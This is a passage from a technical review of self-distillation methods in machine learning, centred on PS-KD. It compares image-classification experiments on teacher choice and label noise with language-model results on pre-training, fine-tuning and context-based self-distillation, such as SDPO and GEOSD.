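A more accurate teacher can also produce a less accurate student. Müller and colleagues trained two teachers on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, one with hard targets and dropout and the other with label smoothing instead of dropout. The teacher trained with label smoothing had a lower error (0.59% against 0.67%), but its student had a higher one (0.91% against 0.74%). If the test set is the standard one of 10,000 digits, the students' error counts differ by 17 images, which could be chance.

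Their experiment on CIFAR-10 is more convincing. They distilled a 56-layer network into the much older AlexNet, using only the teacher's predictions. To compare methods fairly, they measured how much probability each kind of target assigned to the wrong classes. When they used temperature to soften the predictions of a teacher trained on hard labels, its students beat students trained with label smoothing. Teachers trained with label smoothing became more accurate up to a smoothing weight of 0.6, but their students performed the same as or worse than a student trained directly with label smoothing.

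Müller and colleagues explain this by how label smoothing changes the network's internal features. It pulls the features of a class's images into a tight cluster at an equal distance from every other class. All images of a class then get nearly the same probabilities for the wrong classes, so a student can't learn from them, for example, which dogs look like wolves.

A teacher's accuracy is therefore a poor predictor of its usefulness. PS-KD also trains each of its teachers on soft targets, but those targets keep the ratios between the wrong classes' probabilities from the previous prediction, so they shouldn't erase this information as label smoothing does. Adding label smoothing to PS-KD might still erase it.

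In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) measured how closely students copy their teachers, using agreement, the share of images for which both networks predict the same class. With a 56-layer teacher and an identical student on CIFAR-100, adding synthetic images to the training set raised agreement on test images but lowered the student's accuracy towards the teacher's. A perfect copy would have the teacher's accuracy, so a self-distilled student can beat its teacher only if it copies the teacher imperfectly. When the teacher was an ensemble of three networks, which is much more accurate than one, agreement and accuracy rose together.

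The student fails to match its teacher fully even on the training images. A 20-layer student that learned only from its teacher's predictions agreed with them on 79% of the training images after 300 epochs and on 83% after 5,000. Stanton and colleagues then started the student from a mixture of the teacher's final weights and random ones. The student settled on a different solution when the teacher's weights made up 25% or less of the mixture, but agreement was close to 100% when they made up 37.5% or more. Starting from the teacher's initial random weights made almost no difference, with 77.1% agreement on test images, against 77.2% from different random weights.

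A PS-KD student starts each epoch with its teacher's weights. It should therefore stay close to its teacher, at least once the learning rate is low, and the differences between them come from the labels, random augmentation and one epoch of updates. A born-again student starts from random weights and reaches a different solution. The two methods may gain accuracy for different reasons, so success with fully trained teachers is only indirect evidence that a previous-epoch teacher helps.

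Another of their experiments is relevant because a previous-epoch teacher always predicts on images it has trained on. They split CIFAR-100 in half and trained teacher ensembles on one half. Students that distilled on the same half were more accurate than students that distilled on the other half, though they agreed with the teacher less often. Reusing the teacher's training images therefore did not hurt accuracy in this experiment. *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) also reports a weak link between agreement and performance for language models.

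### Teachers from the middle of training

If neither accuracy nor ease of copying makes a good teacher, another measure is needed. *Better Supervisory Signals by Observing Learning Paths* (Ren, Guo and Sutherland, 2022) proposes the distance between the target and the example's true class probabilities. A blurred photograph might be a wolf with probability 0.6 and a dog with probability 0.4, but its label has to be one or the other. The paper builds on a bound by Menon and colleagues on the gap between the loss measured with the training targets and the true expected loss. One term of the bound shrinks as the number of examples grows and the other depends on the targets' average distance from the true probabilities, so with many examples only the second matters.

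One experiment used artificial data, where the true probabilities are known, to test whether training targets closer to those probabilities lead to higher test accuracy. Small three-layer networks were trained on targets made by adding different amounts of noise to the true probabilities. The rank correlation between a target's distance from the truth and the network's test accuracy was −0.93.

Ren and colleagues next trained a network on hard labels and recorded its prediction for each training example at every step. For easy examples, the prediction went straight to the label. For examples whose label was far from the true probabilities, it first moved towards those probabilities, then turned and ended at the label, which they call a zig-zag path.

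Their explanation starts from a formula. After a gradient step on example u, the prediction for another example o changes by approximately

η · A · K(o, u) · (target_u − prediction_u)

where η is the learning rate, A converts changes in logits into changes in probabilities, and K is the neural tangent kernel, which measures the similarity of the two examples. Each example's prediction is therefore subject to two forces. Steps on similar examples pull it towards their labels, and steps on the example itself pull it towards its own.

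An invented example shows how a network can come to fit a wrong label. Suppose a photograph of a dog is labelled "cat", and the training set contains ten similar photographs of dogs with correct labels. Each of the ten has a similarity of 0.5 to the mislabelled photograph, which has a similarity of 1 to itself. At the start the network gives each class a probability of 0.5 for every photograph, so the ten neighbours pull towards "dog" with a force of 10 · 0.5 · 0.5 = 2.5, and the photograph's own label pulls towards "cat" with 0.5. Later the network gives "cat" a probability of 0.02 for each neighbour and "dog" a probability of 0.95 for the mislabelled photograph. The neighbours now pull with only 10 · 0.5 · 0.02 = 0.1, while the wrong label pulls with 0.95, so the prediction moves towards "cat".

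This is why networks fit correct labels before wrong ones. Correct labels agree across similar images, so their pulls add up, whereas random wrong labels pull in different directions. Correct labels have this early advantage only if enough neighbours are correctly labelled. If four of the ten neighbours also had the label "cat", the neighbours' net pull at the start would be 2 · 0.5 · 0.5 = 0.5, no more than that of the photograph's own label.

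To test the idea on real images, Ren and colleagues flipped the labels of 1,000 of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10 and counted how often the network's top prediction was the original label:

| Source of the prediction | Flipped labels recovered |
|---|---|
| Untrained network | about 10% |
| Network at the early-stopping point | about 70% |
| Running average of the predictions up to about that point | over 80% |
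| Network at the end of training | none |

By this measure, the best teacher comes from the middle of training, and a network trained to the end is the worst because it reproduces the wrong labels it was trained on. This agrees with Dong and colleagues' finding that their 80-epoch teacher produced the best student. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) describes stopping training at the turning point as the natural next idea.

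A previous-epoch teacher is at this stage for only part of training. In PS-KD's CIFAR-100 schedule, the mixing weight is 0.21 at epoch 80, so if the teacher's best predictions come at about that time, they make up about a fifth of the target. When the weight is largest, the teacher is nearly fully trained. The evidence for early-stopped teachers therefore supports learning from an incompletely trained network, but not choosing the network from the previous epoch.

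### Averaging over many epochs

The recovery rates also suggest that a single snapshot is noisier than it needs to be. Ren and colleagues found that a ResNet-18's raw predictions for hard CIFAR-10 images jumped almost everywhere during training, and the zig-zag became visible only after smoothing. A teacher taken from the end of one epoch is a single point on this path, so its predictions are probably bad for many images.

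Their method, Filter-KD, keeps a running average for each training example and adds 5% of the newest prediction to it each epoch, so the average prediction in it is about 19 epochs old. The teacher trains until its validation performance calls for stopping, and then a new student trains on the averages alone. The table gives accuracy on Tiny ImageNet with different shares of flipped labels:

| Accuracy (%) | No noise | 5% | 10% | 20% |
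|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard labels | 56.95 | 53.02 | 52.02 | 30.52 |
| Early-stopped teacher | 58.61 | 53.53 | 52.99 | 36.55 |
| Filter-KD | 59.32 | 56.43 | 55.51 | 40.81 |

Averaging helped in every column, and by more when there was noise. The last column needs some caution, because the hard-label network's accuracy fell by one point when wrong labels rose from 5% to 10%, but by more than 21 points when they rose from 10% to 20%. That looks more like a failed training recipe than a smooth effect of noise. On clean data with a ResNet-18, the gain was small, from 95.34% with hard labels to 95.42% with an early-stopped teacher and 95.63% with Filter-KD. In the CIFAR experiments, the method also had little effect when the noise was very high, because the labels of similar images are then no longer reliable.

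Ren and colleagues also tried averaging the network's weights instead of its predictions, as Mean Teacher does. The network converged faster but wasn't a better teacher. Averaged predictions need a table the same size as the one PS-KD saves to disk, so PS-KD could use them without extra storage.

These results are evidence against using a previous-epoch teacher, which is the noisiest option. However, the noise may do less harm in PS-KD because it draws a fresh target every epoch, so errors can partly cancel out over time, whereas a Filter-KD student trains on the same targets throughout and any errors in them persist. None of these experiments compared the two methods directly.

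Snapshot distillation, which uses one teacher for a whole learning-rate cycle, lies between the two. An older teacher has the advantage of differing more from the student and, given the zig-zag, of having had less time to memorise. But the snapshots are taken at the end of each cycle, when the learning rate is lowest and the network fits its labels most closely.

### Choosing the teacher from the training history

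In *Strengthen Out-of-Distribution Detection Capability with Progressive Self-Knowledge Distillation*, Yang and Xu (2025) choose the teacher by testing several past versions of the network, instead of fixing its age in advance. Their goal is out-of-distribution detection, the task of recognising inputs that belong to none of the training classes. For example, a classifier for animals should be unsure about a photograph of a lorry. Their method, PSKD, is different from Kim and colleagues' method, which has almost the same abbreviation.

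Yang and Xu address a problem that arises late in training, when networks memorise atypical examples and become overconfident about them, which makes unfamiliar inputs harder to detect. Earlier remedies made the network forget these examples, but this reduced accuracy on the ordinary classes. Yang and Xu instead let the network learn from a past version of itself. They select that version by how it handles pseudo-outliers, inputs that stand in for data from outside the training classes, rather than by how recent it is. The student learns from this teacher's internal features as well as its predictions.

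They report better accuracy on the ordinary classes and better uncertainty estimates, and the method can be added to most existing detection techniques. Selecting a teacher is useful only if the last epoch is not always the best one. The case for selection is strongest when the network's confidence matters, because memorisation harms confidence before it harms accuracy. In Guo and colleagues' experiment, the NLL began to rise while test error was still falling.

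### What happens to a wrong label under PS-KD

Whether a previous-epoch teacher can correct the label of the mislabelled dog depends on α. Suppose the network predicts "dog" with probability 0.95, as it did in the previous epoch. At α = 0.4, the target is 0.62 for "cat" and 0.38 for "dog", so it still favours the wrong class. At α = 0.8, the target is 0.24 for "cat" and 0.76 for "dog", so it favours the correct class.

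The network still moves towards the wrong label, "cat", because its current probability for "cat" is 0.05 and the target's is 0.24. The label's pull has shrunk from 0.95 to 0.19. The neighbours' pull shrinks by the same factor, from 0.1 to 0.02, if their predictions have settled too. The balance between the two pulls is therefore unchanged, and only weight decay becomes relatively stronger. In the next epoch the teacher gives "dog" a slightly lower probability, the target gives "cat" a slightly higher one, and this continues until the teacher's prediction matches the label.

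A previous-epoch teacher therefore delays the memorisation of a wrong label but does not prevent it, and once the student has memorised the label, the teacher's predictions repeat the error. If the network at this point in training were instead kept fixed as the teacher, with α = 0.8, the target would stay at 0.76 for "dog" and the student's prediction would converge to that value.

The rough model from the section on the loss function, in which each epoch closes a fraction of the gap to the target, shows how much the choice of teacher and schedule could matter. Suppose the fraction is 5% and memorisation begins at epoch 150 of 300. The table gives the share of the probability for "dog" that is left at the end:

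| Target from epoch 150 onwards | Left at epoch 300 |
|---|---|
| Hard labels | under 0.1% |
| Previous epoch, α rising from 0.4 to 0.8 (PS-KD) | 5% |
| Previous epoch, α = 0.8 throughout | 22% |
| Previous epoch, α = 0.95 throughout | 69% |
| Network from epoch 150 as a fixed teacher, α = 0.8 | 80% |

These numbers are calculated, not measured, and the 5% is arbitrary. A smaller fraction, which one would expect after a cut in the learning rate, would leave more in every row. It can also reverse the order of the last two rows. At 1%, a previous-epoch teacher at α = 0.95 would leave 93% and the fixed teacher 84%, because the student would not yet have come down to the fixed teacher's target.

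### Experiments with corrupted labels

Das and Sanghavi measured how the best weight changes when labels are wrong. They froze networks pretrained on ImageNet and trained only a new final layer on each dataset, first on the labels and then with self-distillation. They replaced half of the labels in one of three ways: with random classes, with classes from the same family (one kind of fish for another), or with the classes that a network trained on clean labels most often confused with the right one. The table gives the student's accuracy gain over its teacher in percentage points, averaged over three runs.

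| Dataset and wrong labels | Network | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | Best weight tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech-256, random | ResNet-34 | 5.2 | 8.5 | 10.0 at α = 1.5 |
| | VGG-16 | 0.9 | 2.0 | 5.9 at α = 3.5 |
| CIFAR-100, same family | ResNet-34 | 2.5 | 4.2 | 4.5 at α = 1.2 and 1.5 |
| | VGG-16 | 2.7 | 5.3 | 7.2 at α = 1.7 |
| Food-101, often confused | ResNet-34 | 1.0 | 1.9 | 1.9 at α = 1.2 |
| | VGG-16 | 2.1 | 3.9 | 4.4 at α = 1.5 |

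In all six cases the best weight was above 1, as the ridge theory predicts for noisy labels, although on Food-101 with ResNet-34 a weight of 1 did just as well. The best weight was also above 1 on two smaller datasets, of cars and of flowers, with 30% wrong labels. The gains at the best weight are slightly overstated, because the table shows the best of eight weights by test accuracy, but the rise in accuracy between weights of 0.5 and 1 is large compared with the variation between runs.

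Das and Sanghavi also varied the amount of label noise with α fixed at 1. On Caltech-256 with random errors, the gain was 2.5 points with 10% wrong labels, 6.1 with 30% and 8.5 with 50%. On clean labels there was no gain, with changes of −0.04 points on Caltech-256, −0.2 on CIFAR-100 and −0.4 on Food-101. PS-KD and born-again networks, by contrast, improve on clean data. Das and Sanghavi trained only the student's last layer and used no augmentation, so the student had little room to overfit clean labels or learn different features.

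Takanami and colleagues used a similar design for a harder kind of noise. They trained the last layer of a pretrained network to tell cats from dogs in CIFAR-10 after flipping 40% of the labels, and repeated each measurement ten times. With a moderate number of training images, one round of self-distillation improved the result by about 5%. With many images it made virtually no difference, because the teacher was already good. Their theory predicts that the gain also disappears with very few images, but they couldn't make the training set small enough to see this. These results fit the account of neighbours and labels, because with two classes and 40% of labels wrong, the correct majority is small and becomes reliable only in a larger group of similar images.

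The students did well even when trained only on the teacher's predicted class, which carries no information about confidence or similarity between classes. Soft predictions had a clearer advantage on smaller training sets. The gains were smaller overall with a larger pretrained network, which had a higher starting accuracy.

Both studies used a finished teacher and a frozen network, so they show how much a good teacher can correct but not whether a previous-epoch teacher would do the same. It is also unsafe to assume that a weight above 1 would work in PS-KD, because in the ridge model the best weight for a previous-epoch teacher is always below 1.

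Two methods for noisy labels, early-learning regularisation (Liu and colleagues) and self-adaptive training, take their teacher from the run itself by keeping a running average of the network's predictions. According to Ren and colleagues, both rely on the same spontaneous correction as Filter-KD. Liu and colleagues proved for a linear model that stopping at a suitable early point gives better predictions than training on. In their tests, simply pulling the network towards the running average, a teacher that follows its student, did not prevent memorisation. Preventing it required a term that strengthens early predictions instead of merely preserving them. Dong and colleagues' sharpened predictions have the same effect.

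### The timing of the weight

PS-KD's linear schedule gives the teacher the smallest share when its predictions on mislabelled images are at their best, and the largest share when it has probably learned the wrong labels. On CIFAR-100 the learning rate is first cut at epoch 150, and Guo and colleagues saw overfitting begin at a cut of this kind. At that epoch α is 0.4, so the given label still has at least 60% of the target. The teacher cannot give another class more weight than the given label until epoch 188, and by then, in the rough model, only about a third of the correct prediction is left.

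This suggests that, for a dataset with many wrong labels, the weight should rise earlier and further and reach its maximum just before memorisation starts. The weight in *ProSelfLC* has roughly this shape, and its advantage over a constant weight was much larger with wrong labels than with clean ones. A practitioner can find the start of memorisation by watching the NLL on held-out data in an ordinary run. The turning point may be less distinct if the held-out data also has wrong labels, as real data usually would.

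A very high mixing weight slows learning on rare and difficult images as much as on mislabelled ones, since the loss can't distinguish them. Large weights also did worse than hard labels on ImageNet. When most labels are correct, there is less need to guard against wrong ones, and the memorised examples are mostly ambiguous, so raising the weight late and moderately does little harm.

If many labels are wrong, changing the teacher is probably more effective than changing the schedule. The training loop can stop replacing the teacher when the NLL starts to rise, and use that network, or a running average of its predictions, for the rest of the run. In PS-KD, this means skipping one line of the loop after a given epoch. The mixing weight can then keep rising without training the student on its own mistakes.

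## Experiments with language models

At each position in a text, a language model predicts the next token by assigning a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the actual next token serves as the label. PS-KD therefore applies to language models in principle, and it raised translation scores on small datasets. It fits poorly with pre-training, the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns from a large body of general text.

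### Why pre-training rarely has a previous epoch

Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) point out in *Pre-training under infinite compute* that much work on pre-training assumes an unlimited supply of text, so the model always trains on fresh data. A model that reads each passage once has no earlier prediction for it. It also has little chance to memorise the passage, so there is less overfitting for a regulariser to prevent. An older copy of the model could still predict the new text, as in Mean Teacher, but while fresh text is available, the compute for the extra forward pass could instead be used to train on about a third more of it.

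When a model trains on the same text for several epochs, the remaining obstacle to PS-KD is storing the previous epoch's predictions. *Geometric Self-Distillation for Reasoning Generalization* (Jukić and Titov, 2026) trains models with vocabularies of about 100,000 to 152,000 tokens. With 152,000 tokens and 4 bytes per probability, the predictions take 608 KB for each position in the text, or about 120 TB for a small corpus of 200 million tokens. Keeping only the five largest probabilities at each position would cut this to about 8 GB. Alternatively, a frozen copy of a small model could recompute the predictions and would need only about a gigabyte of memory. PS-KD would therefore be feasible on a small corpus with many epochs.

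### Repeating a fixed corpus

Kim, Kotha and colleagues studied pre-training with limited text and ample compute, because web text grows by about 3% a year while the compute spent on pre-training grows fourfold. They trained models with 300 million parameters on 200 million tokens of web text and measured the loss (negative log-likelihood per token) on held-out text. With the usual weight decay of 0.1, the models overfitted when trained for too many epochs. The researchers then tuned the learning rate, number of epochs and weight decay together until no single change helped. The best run, with 16 epochs and a weight decay of 1.6, reached a loss of 3.57.

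For self-distillation, a teacher of the same size as the student was trained first, and 10 billion tokens of text were sampled from it without a prompt. The student was then trained from random weights on a mixture of real and teacher-written text.

| Model | Parameters | Loss on held-out text |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned baseline | 300 million | 3.57 |
| Student of one teacher of the same size | 300 million | 3.43 |
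| Student of an ensemble of eight | 300 million | 3.36 |
| The ensemble itself | 2.4 billion | 3.32 |

A 0.14 drop in loss means that the student gives the correct next token about 15% higher probability, on geometric average. The losses of identical runs differed by only about 0.008, so the gain is not due to chance. One teacher provided more than half of the ensemble's advantage over the baseline. The student's loss also equals what the team's fitted curve predicts for a single tuned model of unlimited size.

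The best ratio of real to teacher-written batches was 1:3 for self-distillation and 1:9 for the ensemble, probably because eight models write more varied text. Every target is a hard label, either the actual next token in a real batch or the token the teacher sampled in a synthetic one, so this ratio is not a mixing weight in the sense of PS-KD. Over many samples, the synthetic tokens teach the student the teacher's probabilities, as soft targets would, but only in passages that the teacher wrote.

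The student still needed real text. One trained on a 1:1 mixture of real and synthetic text reached a loss of 3.44, but one trained on synthetic text alone reached 4.07, worse than its teacher's 3.71. The teacher was weaker than the tuned baseline because the team trained it for longer with less weight decay. Distilling from the tuned baseline also gave 3.44, so a much better teacher did not produce a better student, as in several of the image experiments.

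Adding the synthetic text to the mixture lowered the best weight decay from 1.6 to the usual 0.1, which suggests that the text acts as a regulariser and replaces the heavy weight decay. But there are other possible explanations for the result. The student trains on far more varied text than the baseline, which repeats the same 200 million tokens 16 times. Kim, Kotha and colleagues also cite a theory by Allen-Zhu and Li, in which a student trained from a new random initialisation learns features that its teacher missed and so combines the two models. A previous-epoch teacher shares the student's training history, so it would bring little of this benefit. The result is therefore good evidence for a second complete round on scarce text, but only weak evidence for PS-KD.

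Under heavy weight decay, the loss fell slowly at first and then quickly near the end of the run. A previous-epoch teacher would be poor for most of such a run, which favours giving it a small mixing weight early on.

### Fine-tuning on labelled data

Fine-tuning usually makes several passes over a small labelled dataset, so the model from an earlier epoch can serve as the teacher, but whether soft targets help there is less clear. In *Do we need Label Regularization to Fine-tune Pre-trained Language Models?*, Kobyzev, Jafari and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned three small models on seven text classification tasks with five random seeds. They compared hard labels with label smoothing, self-distillation from a copy of the same model that had finished training, and distillation from a larger model. They also trained one of the three architectures from random weights.

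| Average test score | Hard labels | Label smoothing | Self-distillation | Larger teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilRoBERTa | 79.8 | 79.4 | 79.8 | 79.9 |
| BERT-small | 75.2 | 75.6 | 75.1 | 75.5 |
| DistilGPT-2 | 74.2 | 74.3 | 74.9 | 74.6 |
| DistilRoBERTa from random weights | 60.6 | 60.7 | 61.1 | 61.5 |

Kobyzev and colleagues conclude that none of the methods meaningfully helps a pre-trained model. The 0.8-point gain from self-distillation with DistilGPT-2 is an exception, since it is larger than the variation between runs. However, about four fifths of it came from a single task, judging whether sentences are grammatical, and there was no gain on the validation sets.

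Kobyzev and colleagues first suspected that soft targets helped little because most of the tasks have only two or three classes. A task with 64 classes showed no gain either, so they examined pre-training as a possible cause. On a sentiment task with eight seeds, distillation made no significant difference to a pre-trained DistilRoBERTa (p = 0.94) but a significant one to the same network trained from scratch (p = 0.01). In a check on CIFAR-100, label smoothing improved a ResNet-18 by 1.0 point when training started from random weights and by 0.5 points after pre-training on ImageNet. Pre-training thus seems to provide some of the regularisation itself, though in the image test it only halved the benefit of soft targets. They have no theoretical explanation for this.

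Two years later, Fu and colleagues reported much larger gains from their teacher one training step old. The method processes each example twice, so they also compared it with fine-tuning for twice as many epochs. The table shows some of their accuracies in percent:

| Model and task | Fine-tuning | Twice as many epochs | Teacher, constant weight | Teacher, varying weight and temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
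| RoBERTa, does one sentence imply another? | 64.9 | 73.3 | 79.1 | 79.8 |
| BERT, the same task | 69.3 | 69.7 | 71.1 | 71.9 |
| RoBERTa, duplicate questions | 91.4 | 91.7 | 92.9 | 93.5 |
| Llama-3-8B, school mathematics | 51.5 | 52.3 | 57.1 | 58.9 |
| Llama-2-7B, common sense | 37.4 | 52.5 | 70.1 | 85.2 |

The 48-point gain in the last row is too large to come from regularising a well-trained model. Doubling the epochs alone added 15 points there, so the ordinary run had stopped far too early. Ordinary fine-tuning probably also left DeBERTa-large poorly trained on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions. It reached 63.6%, compared with 65.6% for the full method, while answering "yes" every time is right for about 62% of the validation questions. Fu and colleagues also found that the gradients in this model's lower layers vanished early in ordinary fine-tuning but not with the teacher.

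The teacher may therefore have helped mainly by improving runs that were failing. Kobyzev and colleagues fine-tuned for 30 epochs, which left less room for this effect. The extra benefit of varying the weight and temperature is also hard to judge, because Fu and colleagues do not report variation between runs in their tables. On the sentence-implication task, Kobyzev and colleagues' validation scores typically varied by about a point between seeds, more than the 0.7 and 0.8 points in the first two rows.

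Text generation required a further change because a model may write answers of different lengths to the same question at different steps, so the old and new predictions can't be matched position by position. Fu and colleagues instead add up the probabilities over all positions into one vector, with an entry for each token in the vocabulary, and match the old and new vectors. The vector shows which words the answer is likely to contain but not their order, so "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" have almost the same vector.

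### Teachers with extra context

By 2026, much of the work on self-distillation in language models concerned a different method, in which the teacher is the same model with a more informative prompt. The student first writes an answer y to a problem x. The program then runs the model again on the same answer, this time with extra context c, such as a reference solution, in its prompt. At every position t, training moves the student's prediction towards the prediction made with the extra context:

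L = Σ_t KL( p(· | x, y_<t) ‖ p(· | x, c, y_<t) )

Here y_<t is the answer before position t, and the second distribution is treated as a constant. The loss contains no label, so the mixing weight is 1.

The extra context gives the teacher information that the student lacks. Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, measured the effect on 100 mathematics problems that were hard for a 7-billion-parameter model. Without extra context, the model solved 30% of them and wrote about 13,000 tokens per answer. With a full solution in its prompt, it solved 98% and wrote about 1,900. Jukić and Titov looked at the positions where an untrained student was least certain of the next token. At 27% of these positions, the teacher assigned a probability of at least 0.8 to a token to which the student assigned at most 0.1.

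In PS-KD, the teacher and student receive the same input, so any gain must come from softer targets, a different view of an image or the teacher's age. A teacher that is also given the solution can improve the student by passing on information from it, or harm the student by passing on confidence that the student's own input doesn't justify. Results with such teachers, good or bad, are therefore weak evidence about regularisation.

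Kim, Luo and colleagues trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on about 14,000 mathematics problems with self-distillation policy optimisation (SDPO). When the teacher saw full solutions, accuracy fell by about 40% on AIME 2024, a set of competition problems outside the training data, and by about 15% on an easier set. Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers slightly improved both scores.

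They trace the loss to missing expressions of doubt, such as "wait" and "maybe", which often come before a model corrects itself. In a simpler test, they fine-tuned the model on 800 of its own correct answers. Its accuracy on AIME 2024 fell from 54.8% to 51.0% when it had written the answers without help, and to 20.2% when it had written them with the solution in view. Penalising ten words that express doubt during ordinary reinforcement learning also lowered accuracy, though by less than SDPO did.

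Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Self-Distillation Improve Reasoning?*, re-examined coding gains that the developers of SDPO had reported. The original experiment trained and tested on the same 131 programming problems, with some test cases held back. Adhinarta and colleagues split the problems into two halves and trained on one. The table gives the change in accuracy after 200 updates, in points:

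| Model | SDPO, training problems with new test cases | SDPO, new problems | Reinforcement learning, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +18.4 | −2.5 | +3.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | +17.2 | −0.5 | +4.9 |
| Olmo-3-7B | +16.7 | −9.9 | +2.6 |

The students had learned solutions to particular problems that also passed new test cases, but the skill did not transfer to other problems. One problem is worth about 1.5 points in a half of this size, so the small changes mean little. The fall of almost ten points with Olmo is harder to dismiss. SDPO also generalised badly in science. Training with SDPO on any one of four subjects lowered average accuracy in the other domains by 7 to 17 points, whereas reinforcement learning raised it by about one point.

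In another experiment, the team tested on-policy self-distillation (OPSD), a related method for mathematics, after replacing the teacher's reference solution with one for a different problem or removing it. Qwen3-8B, tested in the mode where it reasons at length before answering, scored 63.1% before training. It scored 65.0% after training with the right solution, 65.1% with another problem's solution and 65.3% with none. The teacher used this long-reasoning mode while the student trained without it, and most of OPSD's larger gains came from the student learning to reason at length. When the teacher had neither the solution nor the long-reasoning mode, the score was 64.5%. This variant is the closest to ordinary self-distillation, but its gain of 1.4 points is probably overstated, because the team reported the checkpoint with the best average score on the same tests.

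### A penalty for drifting from a recent checkpoint

Jukić and Titov's method, GEOSD, also learns from a teacher that has read the solution, but it adds a second term that closely resembles PS-KD. The program keeps a frozen copy of the student and replaces it every 64 updates. The loss penalises the distance between the predictions of the student and this copy, which both see only the problem and the answer so far. For predictions p and q, the distance is

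d(p, q) = 2 arccos( Σ_k √(p_k q_k) )

The distance between two predictions is zero when they are identical and at most π. For (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) it is 0.24. The loss includes the squared distance multiplied by a strength λ, which is 1 by default. When two predictions are close, the squared distance is about twice their KL divergence, so the penalty affects the student in nearly the same way as the teacher's term in PS-KD.

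The age of the copy is similar too. Each update uses 8 problems from a training set of at most 1,000, so 64 updates cover at least half an epoch. Jukić and Titov tested accuracy on held-out problems from the training source and on four sets of competition problems from elsewhere. These are the results for Qwen3-8B, which scored 61.4% and 51.9% before training:

| Copy replaced every | Approximate epochs | Training source (%) | Other competitions (%) |
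|---|---|---|---|
| 16 updates | 0.13 | 80.2 | 58.8 |
| 32 updates | 0.26 | 82.0 | 59.9 |
| 64 updates | 0.5 | 82.7 | 60.5 |
| 125 updates | 1 | 82.9 | 60.2 |
| 250 updates | 2 | 83.0 | 58.9 |
| Never | – | 71.8 | 55.6 |
| No penalty | – | 83.3 | 53.8 |

A reference copy of the model replaced about once an epoch worked as well as one replaced twice as often, but keeping the original model as a permanent reference held back learning on the training source. The penalty strength λ also has a best value, much as α_T does. Accuracy on the other competitions rose from 53.8% at λ = 0 to 60.5% at λ = 1, then fell to 58.2% at λ = 10.

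The penalty's benefit does not depend on the other parts of GEOSD, which include a different loss for matching the teacher and a special optimiser. Jukić and Titov tried three matching losses with two optimisers. In all six combinations, adding the penalty improved accuracy on the other competitions by 2.0 to 6.7 points and lowered it on the training source by at most 1.1 points. With the usual KL loss, however, the model still ended below its starting accuracy on the other competitions.

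The two studies got different results on whether the teacher should change during training. Kim, Luo and colleagues did better with the original model as a fixed teacher than with a running average of the student's weights, because a more confident student produced a still more confident teacher. When Jukić and Titov trained without the penalty, a running-average teacher scored 56.4%, a fixed teacher 55.7%, and the current student as its own teacher 53.8%. Their average took in new weights ten times more slowly than Kim, Luo and colleagues' did, which may explain why the two studies differ. With the penalty, all the moving teachers scored between 60.5% and 61.2%, and the fixed one scored 57.9%.

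As in PS-KD, the pull towards the older copy disappears once the student stops changing. Jukić and Titov warn that the student and the copy can drift together over longer runs, and their own runs lasted only 625 updates. The penalty in GEOSD restrains the influence of a teacher that has access to the answers, whereas the older copy in PS-KD counteracts overfitting to labels. GEOSD is therefore good evidence that keeping a model close to a recent version of itself can protect its existing abilities, but it does not show that a previous-epoch teacher would improve language models trained on labels.
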